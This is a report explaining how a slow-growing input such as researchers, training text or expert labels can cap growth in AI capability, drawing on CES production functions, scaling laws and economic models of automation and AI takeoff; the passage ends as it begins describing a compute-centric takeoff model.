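# Growth ceilings set by the slowest input when the inputs to AI capability are poor substitutes

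## How a scarce input limits growth when inputs are complements

A growth ceiling is the long-run limit that a slow-growing input sets on the growth of anything that needs several inputs at once. The idea comes from economics, where it helps explain why rapid progress in farming and manufacturing has not made whole economies grow ever faster. Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from performing a modest share of cognitive tasks to all of them.

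To build more capable systems, AI developers need inputs such as algorithms, data, experiments, the labour of human researchers and computation. They use computation to train the final model (training compute), test research ideas (experiment compute) and run trained models (inference compute). Some inputs can multiply within a year, while others, such as the number of experienced researchers, grow slowly. The fast-growing inputs would determine the rate of progress if developers could use them to make up for any shortage of the others. Otherwise, the slow-growing inputs would eventually limit progress, and further growth in the fast ones would add less and less.

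### The elasticity of substitution and the CES function

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a producer that minimizes its costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and such a producer, say a laboratory, responds by using 0.5% more compute per researcher, then σ is 0.5. Inputs are complements when σ is below one, and in that case even an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a fixed supply of the other.

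To turn σ into a statement about growth, economists need a formula that combines inputs into output. The usual choice is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, as Biddle recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020). With two inputs X₁ and X₂ it reads

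Y = (a₁·X₁^ρ + a₂·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, the weights a₁ and a₂ sum to one, and ρ is the substitution parameter, which is negative whenever σ is below one. Each additional input adds another term.

The function is a type of average that statisticians call the power mean, as Jones (2010) notes in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (published in a journal in 2011). At ρ = 1 (σ infinite), it is the arithmetic mean, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0 (σ = 1), it becomes the geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. At ρ = −1 (σ = 1/2), it is the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches −∞ (σ = 0), it becomes the minimum, so output equals the smallest input in suitable units. Economists call this last case fixed proportions, or Leontief, and an example is a car, which gains nothing from a second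 steering wheel.

The lower the elasticity of substitution, σ, the more the scarce input limits output. If two inputs have equal weights and there are 100 units of one but only 1 of the other, output is 50.5 when they are perfect substitutes, about 30 at σ = 2, 10 at σ = 1, about 3.3 at σ = 2/3, about 2 at σ = 1/2, and 1 under fixed proportions.

### Why growth falls towards the slowest input

The growth result follows from the CES function in three steps.

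Raise X₁ by one per cent and leave X₂ alone. Output rises by s₁ per cent, where

s₁ = a₁·X₁^ρ / (a₁·X₁^ρ + a₂·X₂^ρ).

Swapping the subscripts in the same expression gives s₂, and the two sum to one. If the producer chooses the cheapest mix at market prices, s₁ is also the first input's share of total cost, so one can in principle read it off a budget. But an AI laboratory that would buy more chips at the going price and cannot get them spends a smaller share on chips than their contribution to output would justify.

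When both inputs grow, their contributions add up:

growth of Y = s₁ × growth of X₁ + s₂ × growth of X₂.

Output growth is thus a weighted average of input growth, with the shares as weights. This holds at every σ.

The value of σ determines how the input shares change over time. The ratio of two inputs' shares is s₁/s₂ = (a₁/a₂)·(X₁/X₂)^ρ, which grows at the rate ρ × (growth of X₁ − growth of X₂). If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the faster-growing input's share shrinks exponentially towards zero. The slowest input's share tends to one, and output growth tends to that input's growth rate. If σ equals one, the shares are constant and output growth stays at the same average. If σ is above one, the fastest input's share tends to one, and output growth rises towards that input's growth rate.

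When an input becomes plentiful, its relative price falls. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, buyers increase its relative quantity by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so its share of total spending shrinks. In rich countries, for example, agricultural output has risen greatly while agriculture's share of national income has dwindled.

Suppose two inputs each start with a share of one half, and one grows 5-fold a year while the other grows 1.5-fold. In log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, these rates are 1.61 and 0.41. Log points can be averaged directly, so output growth starts at 1.01 log points, or about 2.7-fold a year, whatever σ is. After that, output growth depends on σ.

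| Years elapsed | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.95 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.61 |

*Output growth in log points a year, when one input grows 5-fold and the other 1.5-fold.*

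At σ = 2/3, growth after five years is close to the limit set by the slow input. At σ = 0.95 the long-run limit is the same 0.41, but growth after five years is still 0.91. Growth loses half of its excess over the limit in about 11 months at σ = 1/2, just under two years at σ = 2/3 and 17 years at σ = 0.95. A forecaster who knows only that σ is below one therefore knows what limit growth will approach, but not whether it will get close within the period of interest.

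Output growth falls toward 0.41, so at any particular date it is still above that figure. The figure is a ceiling in the sense that even a lasting increase in the growth of the fast input cannot stop output growth from falling toward it.

### Level ceilings, growth ceilings and the gain from an unlimited input

If the slow input stays fixed instead of growing, output has a level ceiling, a highest value that it can approach but never pass. If the input grows slowly, output has no highest value, but its growth rate still has a ceiling. People who argue about bottlenecks sometimes confuse the two. A laboratory with a fixed research staff eventually stops improving, while one whose staff grows 10% a year can keep improving forever at a modest rate.

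The height of a level ceiling has a simple formula. Start from a mix in which an input has cost share s, and let its supply grow without limit while everything else stays fixed. With ρ negative, X₁^ρ shrinks to zero, so the first term of the CES function disappears. The remaining term made up a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Raising that fraction to the power 1/ρ gives the factor by which output can grow:

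maximum gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a formula for factor shares in an economy made up of many tasks. The same expression follows from that formula, and economists can use the expression to ask how much unlimited machine intelligence would add to national output.

| Cost share of the unlimited input | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 0.95 |
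|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | about 500,000-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 10¹⁹-fold |

*Highest possible gain in output from an unlimited supply of one input.*

If compute accounts for half of all costs, infinite compute would double output when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1/2, and multiply it by about half a million when σ is 0.95. The inputs are complements in both cases, so output has a ceiling, but the second ceiling is too high to matter for planning over the next decade.

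A fixed slow input caps the level of output, but if that input grows, the cap rises with it and eventually limits how fast output can grow. In the earlier example, the inputs grow 5-fold and 1.5-fold a year. With σ = 2/3, output could rise at most 4-fold if the slow input stayed at its starting value. Because that input grows 1.5-fold a year, the cap does too, and after five years it is about 30 times the starting output. Output has by then grown about 28-fold, so from there on it can grow only about as fast as the cap. At σ = 0.95, output has grown 121-fold after five years but is still far below its cap of about 4 million times the starting output.

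The contrast is starker if the fast input grows 50-fold a year instead of 5-fold. At σ = 2/3, output after five years is about 30 times its starting value, about 10% more than with 5-fold growth. Output growth in the fifth year is lower than in the 5-fold case because output got close to its limit sooner. At σ = 0.95, the same change raises the five-year gain from 121-fold to about 6,900-fold.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Estimates of σ come from mixes that firms have used, but the unlimited-input formula applies them to a mix nobody has seen, with an infinite amount of one input and a fixed amount of another. Two inputs might replace each other fairly well near today's proportions but hardly at all once there is a thousand times as much of one as the other. If so, the ceiling is much lower than an estimate of 0.95 implies. The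 ceiling could also be higher than the estimate implies, since people who face an extreme shortage have a strong reason to invent ways around it.

### From horn quintets to weak links

The argument goes back at least to Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of labour grows at a steady rate r, and a second sector, where it does not grow. Baumol's extreme example of the second sector was live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to use less. As wages rise with productivity in the progressive sector, performances keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

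What follows depends on demand. If people keep spending the same proportion of their money on each sector, the stagnant sector's output dwindles relative to the other's. That corresponds to σ = 1, and growth need not slow. Baumol then asked what happens if society insists on keeping the two outputs in the same ratio, which is fixed proportions, σ = 0. Labour has to drift into the stagnant sector, and the growth rate of the economy becomes

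r/(1 + c·e^(rt)),

where c is the initial ratio of labour in the stagnant sector to labour in the progressive one, and the total labour force is constant. With labour split evenly at the start and r at 3% a year, growth begins at 1.5%, falls to about 0.55% after 50 years and keeps falling towards zero. The formula is the weighted average from above in another dress: r multiplied by the share of labour still in the progressive sector. Economists call the phenomenon Baumol's cost disease.

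Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, approached scarcity through the quality of work. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's model, a product passes through n tasks, and each worker's skill is the expected fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to these fractions multiplied together, so ten workers who each preserve 95% of the value jointly preserve about 60%. Adding workers cannot make up for low skill, because the model does not let two mediocre chefs replace one good one. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, find the same mechanism in William Shockley's 1957 paper on the productivity of researchers, a subject closer to this report's.

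Kremer's function multiplies qualities together, so σ between them is one, unlike in the CES functions with σ below one that later writers often mention alongside it. The bottleneck arises because no task can be done better than perfectly, so even when nine tasks are done flawlessly, output still depends on how well the tenth is done. In terms of quantities, the theory is an extreme case, and Jones reads it as one in which all inputs combine in fixed proportions. He replaced it with the CES form so that the strength of the complementarity could vary.

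Jones wanted to know why incomes in the richest countries exceed those in the poorest more than 50-fold. Instructions for making socks are of little use to a firm that cannot import knitting machines or rely on its electricity supply, and a chain of such weak links might turn moderate problems into enormous income gaps. He found that a separate force, the use of firms' products as inputs by other firms, had a large effect that was easy to quantify. The effects of complementarity were subtler and often smaller than one might expect, because possibilities for substitution weakened them. Showing that an input is essential to AI research is therefore not enough to conclude that it must soon limit growth.

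### Automation moves tasks from a slow input to a fast one

The analysis so far assumes that the same tasks always need the slow input, but automation changes which tasks need it. Most later work on AI bottlenecks draws on the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). In that model, output is a CES combination of many tasks, with σ below one. People perform the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and capital performs the rest. Machines completely replace people within each automated task, but the tasks remain complements to one another.

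Raising the automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines can perform, has two effects. Capital spreads over more tasks, so each gets less of it. Labour concentrates on fewer tasks, so each gets more. As long as machines are plentiful and people scarce, the second effect is the one that counts, and automation works like an increase in the productivity of labour. If capital is so abundant that only labour limits output, the equations of Aghion and colleagues make output proportional to

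labour × (1/(1 − automated share))^(1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 1/2, automating half of all tasks raises output 4-fold. Output doubles once because inputs with a cost share of one half become unlimited. It doubles again because everyone moves to the remaining tasks, which then have twice as many people each. If staff could not move, perhaps because a chip designer cannot do a statistician's work, output would only double. With reassignment, the gain would still be finite at higher levels of automation, reaching 100-fold if 90% of tasks were automated and 10,000-fold if 99% were.

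A single burst of automation raises output but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, whereas continuing automation can raise the growth rate too. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction m of the remaining human tasks each year. The number of workers per remaining task then grows without limit, even if the workforce stays the same size, and output can grow m/(1 − σ) faster than labour. With σ = 1/2 and m = 1%, that adds 2 percentage points a year. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy, in which growth settles at 2% and the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. About two thirds of income still goes to labour, because the few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive. Automation can raise growth only so far, because capital becomes the scarce input if automation grows faster than investment.

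In a task model with steady automation, the growth ceiling is the growth of the workforce plus m/(1 − σ), which can be far higher than the growth of the workforce alone. Labour stops limiting growth only at full automation. Jones and Tonetti point out that when machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so the switch itself brings almost no gain. The gain comes later, as the task improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people. They also note that once automation can respond to prices, σ between tasks is no longer the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. Estimates of how easily firms replace labour with machines over a decade may therefore mostly measure automation, and they can be much higher than σ between tasks.

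Aghion and colleagues justify assuming that σ is below one by pointing to history. If σ were above one, research would not require people, and ordinary capital accumulation would already have produced explosive growth without AI. This argument is reasonable for economies, because explosive growth has had centuries to appear. It is much weaker support for assuming that σ is below one for the inputs to a particular line of research, such as compute and programmers inside an AI company.

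### The research equation

Algorithms differ from the other inputs in that research produces them, and research has inputs of its own. A standard equation describes the process:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, or of technology in general, and dA/dt is its improvement per unit of time. R is research effort, the combined contribution of people, AI systems and compute to finding better algorithms. The constant θ sets the units. The exponent λ gives the return to more effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They make further progress easier in absolute terms if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

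φ could be negative for two reasons. Researchers may find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones for later, or each generation may have more to learn before it can contribute. Aghion and colleagues remark that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge than a person might avoid the second problem. A shortage of easy ideas would still slow it as much as it slows people.

Dividing the equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is θ·R^λ/A^(1 − φ). For this to stay constant when φ is below one, numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, which gives

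long-run growth of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of R.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a value of about 0.32 for λ/(1 − φ) for United States productivity, taken from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort growing 10% a year would sustain productivity growth of about 3% a year.

The ceiling acts through research effort, R. If R is a CES combination of compute and human labour with σ below one, its growth falls towards that of the slower input, and the growth of A falls with it. If we apply the earlier example to R and borrow 0.32 purely for illustration, sustained growth of A would fall from 0.32 log points a year to 0.13, or from about 38% to 14%. A shortage of either research input slows algorithmic progress even if the finished algorithms combine perfectly well with everything else.

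The equation also shows why it matters so much whether research is fully automated. Aghion and colleagues consider a simplified economy in which machines do all the research and their number keeps pace with A. With λ = 1 the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1 + φ), and for any positive φ its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result is best read as growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it. If people remain necessary for even a few research tasks, whether this explosion can occur depends on σ. It does not occur if σ is below one, but it can at σ = 1. In one of their examples with σ = 1, machines perform only half of the tasks in research and half in the production of goods, φ is 1/2, and output still explodes if a 1% rise in A increases output by more than 0.5%.

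### What "capability growth" means depends on the scale

Economists measure output in money or physical units, but AI capability has no natural unit, and its growth ceiling depends on the scale chosen. If one observer measures capability as Y and another as Y², they rank all systems the same way, but the second reports twice the growth in log points and twice the growth ceiling. Growth tends to the growth rate of the slowest input only on a scale where doubling all inputs doubles the measure.

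Test scores are even less suitable. A score that runs from 0 to 100% must stop growing near the top even if every input is abundant, so a flattening curve is no evidence of a bottleneck. On a scale that rises by one point whenever inputs double, steady exponential growth in inputs appears as a straight line, and the score's percentage growth rate falls each year because the same gain is divided by a larger score.

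Changing the measure of output in this way doesn't affect σ, because σ depends only on which mixes of inputs give equal results. Changing how the inputs are measured can affect it. For example, two inputs with σ = 2/3 have σ = 1/2 if each is measured by its square root. Which input is slowest can also depend on whether one counts, say, words of training text or the useful information in them. How meaningful an estimate of σ is therefore depends on how the inputs are measured.

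Computing power has grown far faster than what people produce with it, because other inputs have held production back. Aghion and colleagues compare the Colossus machine of 1943, which performed 500,000 operations per second, with the fastest supercomputer of 2016 and find that speed increased by a factor of about 10¹¹. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

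Many models of takeoff measure capability by effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of the two factors. This measure implies that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between hardware and algorithms is one, so neither can impose a ceiling on the other. In such a model, a scarce input can still slow progress, but only by slowing the growth of the hardware stock or the research that improves algorithms.

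## Model size and training data in language-model scaling laws

A σ of one is only an assumption for hardware and algorithms, but researchers have measured how well a language model's size and the amount of text it learns from substitute for each other. They train hundreds of small models with different mixes of size and text, then fit a formula, the scaling law, that predicts performance from both. When the best-known scaling law is treated as a production function, size and text are complements, so a fixed stock of text limits the level of performance that models can reach, however large they get. Whether data is the slowest-growing input is disputed.

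### The three terms of the law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. The results fitted the formula

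loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated (this A is not the quality of algorithms from the research equation). The loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and at a loss of 2 the typical probability is about 14%.

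E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well developers train the model. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of computation allows either a larger model or more text. Most developers had been using extra computation to enlarge their models while keeping the text at about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion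 tokens with the same amount of computation.

The recommendation held up better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They noticed that the original formula called for about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods in the same paper also pointed to about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and the paper had rounded an exponent too coarsely. The corrected law is

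loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

and its best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Both papers are now history, in the sense that the runs behind them are tiny by current standards. But the formula is still the field's default, and economists still build on it.

### Why the law implies σ of about 0.74

The elasticity of substitution depends only on which mixes of N and D give the same loss, so E has no effect on it. Suppose that a = b. Subtract E from the loss and raise what remains to the power −1/a:

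Y = (A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−a))^(−1/a).

Y rises as the loss falls, and it doubles when N and D both double. Apart from the choice of units, Y is the CES function with ρ = −a. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, σ = 1/(1 + a), which is 0.74 when a = 0.35. When the exponents differ slightly, as the corrected ones do, σ varies with the mix of N and D, but only between 0.73 and 0.74.

Researchers often describe model size (N) and data as independent in this law, because extra data reduces the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. They are still poor substitutes, since no increase in N, however large, reduces the data term.

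When a developer has balanced model size and training text for the lowest loss, each input accounts for about half of the loss above E. If the developer then runs out of new text, even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of that loss. With enough new text, multiplying both N and D by seven, which takes about 50 times the computation, would have done the same. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites growth in frontier training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year. At that pace, balanced growth would achieve the same reduction in a little over two and a half years.

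Newer measurements also put σ below one, though they disagree on how far below. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the standard law makes its largest errors where size and data are far out of balance. That is the region that matters for a data shortage. Their replacement is

loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

The outer exponent k changes how much loss each mix produces but not which mixes are equivalent, so σ still follows from a and b. The fitted exponents imply σ between 0.72 and 0.76 on a public set of 404 training runs, and between 0.58 and 0.61 on 134 runs at Meta. With Meta's values, an infinitely large model would be worth only about 6 times the computation, instead of 50. Videau and colleagues think differences in training recipes partly explain why the strength of the interaction varies between datasets, so neither range necessarily applies to other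 training runs.

### The floor that a fixed stock of text sets

As N grows with D fixed, the loss falls toward a floor of E + B/D^b. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the data term is 2085.43/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658, or 0.032, and the floor is 1.849. The last row of the table shows this floor beside the one for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens.

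| Parameters | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.066 | 2.022 |
| 70 billion | 1.974 | 1.930 |
| 700 billion | 1.929 | 1.885 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.849 |

*Loss according to the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.*

The third decimal place is kept only for the arithmetic. The standard error of E is 0.03, about as large as the data term at 15 trillion tokens. The reconstructed runs used at most 318 billion tokens, so the calculation extrapolates to almost 50 times as much data. The original, uncorrected constants would give a floor of 1.77.

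The choice of formula matters even more. Fitted to Meta's runs, the standard law implies a floor of about 1.8 at 15 trillion tokens, and the law with the outer exponent implies about 1.5. Neither number is comparable with those in the table, because Meta's runs used a different mix of text. Videau and colleagues explain that the runs cannot show which law is right because none is large enough for the loss to level off, so a slowly shrinking term and a constant floor fit almost equally well. It is therefore much better established that size and data are complements than how high the ceiling is.

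### Why lower loss is not greater capability

The gaps in the table are trivial in units of loss. The corrected law predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla improved on Gopher by more than 7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A small reduction in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do, and no scaling law of this kind predicts how large a gain a given reduction will bring.

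Capability can also improve while the loss stays the same. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) points out that better fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and search can significantly improve models whose initial training is already complete. The loss can also fall without a useful gain in capability, because it is an average over ordinary text and a model may get better at predicting common phrases without getting better at useful tasks.

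A lower limit on the loss does not set an upper limit on capability, because capability also depends on other things. Even if it depended only on the loss, its growth ceiling would depend on how capability rises as the loss falls.

### The case that data is the slowest input

Until recently, training data grew fast enough to keep up with compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, a 50-fold rise, or 2.7-fold a year. If model size and text grow in equal proportion, text has to grow only with the square root of compute. Compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, so text needed to grow 2.0- to 2.2-fold. Part of the excess was deliberate. Llama 3's smallest version used 1,875 tokens per parameter, far above the ratio of 20 that minimizes training loss for a given amount of training compute, because a smaller model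 trained for longer takes less compute to run.

But developers achieved this growth largely by drawing on text that people had already written. Farboodi and colleagues describe today's models as ingesting virtually the whole corpus of human work. Existing text can support rapid growth only until a developer has used most of it. After that, growth depends on how fast people write, which doesn't increase when chip factories expand.

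It is hard to tell from a scaling law when the shortage would begin to matter. For a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the largest of the 404 public runs, the standard law fitted by Videau and colleagues gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, or 36 trillion tokens in total. Their own law gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 12 trillion in total. On Meta's runs, the best ratio rises with compute instead of falling, so the direction of the trend is also uncertain.

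Developers can also reuse text, generate it with other models (synthetic data), or let a model practise on tasks, but the original law does not cover these options. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), on training with scarce data, separates the number of distinct tokens from the number of tokens processed. The two were equal in the Chinchilla runs because each model went through its text once. D therefore means fresh text, and the fitted constants do not measure the value of repeated or synthetic tokens. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law in 2023 by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If reuse and synthetic text together made 15 trillion tokens worth 60 trillion, the floor would fall from 1.849 to 1.836.

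In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score for how well it did. When a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, developers can use compute to generate training data, so a shortage of data becomes a shortage of compute. When answers are hard to check, someone with expertise has to judge them. Farboodi and colleagues note that long tasks with rare rewards yield little information per attempt, and that AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to label data. In such fields, experts' time is the slow input, and the case for a bottleneck is stronger than it is for text in general.

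### The case that better algorithms stretch the data

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a lack of high-quality data might hold back capability. But they read Ho and colleagues as arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models achieve more with the same amount of data, in which case data will not become a bottleneck.

Ho and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and added progress over time to the scaling law, so that better algorithms multiply both the effective number of parameters and the effective number of tokens by a constant factor each year. In their preferred version of the law, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They then divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models among larger models, larger datasets,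 better use of parameters and better use of data. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, better use of data accounted for 16.8% of the improvement and better use of parameters for 2.1%, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest. Better use of data accounted for more than better use of parameters in all twelve comparisons.

Data can still become a bottleneck. Suppose that the stock of text stops growing, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress continues at the estimated rate, equivalent to another 2.7-fold a year. If all of this progress makes training use data more efficiently, effective data grows 2.7-fold a year. All extra compute goes into model size, which grows 4.5-fold a year. Data is still the slower input, so growth in Y falls towards 2.7-fold a year. With unlimited text, a developer could have balanced the two inputs and sustained 3.5-fold growth. Running out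 of text would reduce the growth rate by about a fifth in log points. If only half of the algorithmic progress improves data efficiency, the ceiling is 1.6-fold a year and the reduction is about 60%. If none of it does, growth in Y falls towards zero.

So even on favourable assumptions data can be the slowest input, but it need not slow progress much. The twelve comparisons suggest that the favourable assumptions are closer to the truth, but they are not strong evidence, because Ho and colleagues cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. If developers got their gains by discarding poor text, some of the apparent progress in data efficiency came from using up the best text in the stock. In an earlier study of image recognition, by contrast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that most algorithmic progress saved compute rather than data.

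The overall pace, at least, seems to have lasted. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the earlier estimate. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Ho and colleagues warn that some improvements work only at particular scales.

### When the economy produces its own data

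So far the stock of data has come from outside the model. Farboodi and colleagues instead treat data as a by-product of production. A surgeon who operates on camera creates a record that a machine can learn from, and the machine creates more such records once it takes over the operations. A task that lags because it lacks data might therefore catch up simply because people need it done.

They start from a task model like that of Aghion and colleagues but let σ take any positive value. This σ is the elasticity between tasks, which has no connection with the 0.74 between parameters and tokens. Capital here includes AI, and its productivity in task i is

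f_i·D_i^η.

D_i is all the data that past production of the task has generated, and f_i describes how easily machines learn the task. η, which the authors call the degree of diminishing returns to data, is between zero and one. At η = 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by only 15%.

When two automated tasks differ only in their data, with D₁ greater than D₂, buyers' demand and the allocation of capital together make the ratio of their outputs (D₁/D₂)^(ση). Each task's output is also its flow of new data, so if ση is below one, the task with more data gains new data at a lower percentage rate and its proportional lead shrinks, while the lead grows if ση is above one. The threshold is σ = 1/η, where η is the degree of diminishing returns.

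At η = 0.2 this threshold is 5. Suppose one task starts with 100 times as much data as the other.

| σ between tasks | Capital in the data-rich task, relative to the other | New data in the data-rich task, relative to the other | The 100-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 times | 1.6 times | shrinks |
| 2 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | shrinks |
| 5.5 | 63 times | 158 times | grows |

Capital flows to the lagging task only when σ is below one. When σ is between one and the threshold, capital flows to the leading task, but the lead still shrinks because extra data there adds little. Whenever σ is below the threshold, the data of any two tasks settle at a fixed ratio in the long run.

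Balanced growth can still be slow. With a fixed amount of capital, data accumulates at a rate proportional to the current stock raised to the power η. At η = 0.2, the stock eventually grows in proportion to time^1.25, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The model economy approaches full automation, but each halving of the share of tasks that people perform takes 15 times as long as all the time before it. If capital also accumulates, more data makes it more productive, higher output pays for more capital, and growth instead becomes explosive, even when tasks are complements.

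This argument requires productivity to rise without limit as data accumulates. Farboodi and colleagues derive that from the scaling law by dropping the irreducible loss, E, and treating productivity as the reciprocal of the loss, an assumption they call "substantial". If E is kept and parameters are unlimited, going from 1.4 trillion tokens to infinitely many lowers the loss from 1.892 to 1.817, which raises its reciprocal by 4%. They also allow the reciprocal to be raised to a higher power, which would make the gain larger but still finite. They reply that the cost of a machine's work would also fall as capital accumulates, so automation could continue after productivity levelled off. That is reasonable, but continued automation would then depend on investment rather than data.

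The model also requires production to leave usable records that every producer can learn from for free. This condition fails when a hospital keeps its recordings private or a negotiator's skill is never recorded. Firms have begun to record more of this kind of work. Farboodi and colleagues cite reports that Meta planned to capture its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data. Even when data is shared freely, producers ignore its value to others, so the market directs too little capital to data-poor tasks when σ is below the threshold.

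Tasks whose results are hard to check have a low f_i. They still approach a fixed ratio to the others, but with less data and lower productivity. If machines learn nothing from the records because nobody can tell good work from bad, f_i is zero and the mechanism fails. Farboodi and colleagues see today's reliance on paid experts as a start-up problem that better recording and learning will solve. This seems plausible for surgery or driving, where outcomes soon become visible, but less convincing for a research strategy or a legal judgement whose quality may take years to emerge.

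Existing data imbalances would also take a long time to fade, because text and code start with far more data and a lead shrinks only as new data outweighs the old. Data from one task may help with another, and if such spillovers connect all tasks, the model reaches full automation for any value of σ. But strong spillovers within a data-rich group, such as software tasks, can delay automation elsewhere by making capital more valuable where it is already used.

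## Takeoff models that run on a single measure of compute

Farboodi and colleagues let the amount of data determine how well machines perform each task. Two detailed models of AI takeoff, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, leave data out and make what an AI system can do depend only on effective compute. Both models contain bottlenecks, because tasks in the economy are complements, with σ around 0.6 to 0.7. These bottlenecks limit what people gain from AI and how fast research goes, but not what a system can do with a given amount of effective compute. If capability also needs something that grows more slowly than compute, takeoff will last longer than either model implies.

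### From investment to automation in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts if AI could do it profitably after organisations spend at most a year adjusting, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. It counts even if no one has yet deployed AI to do it.

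The model starts with the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

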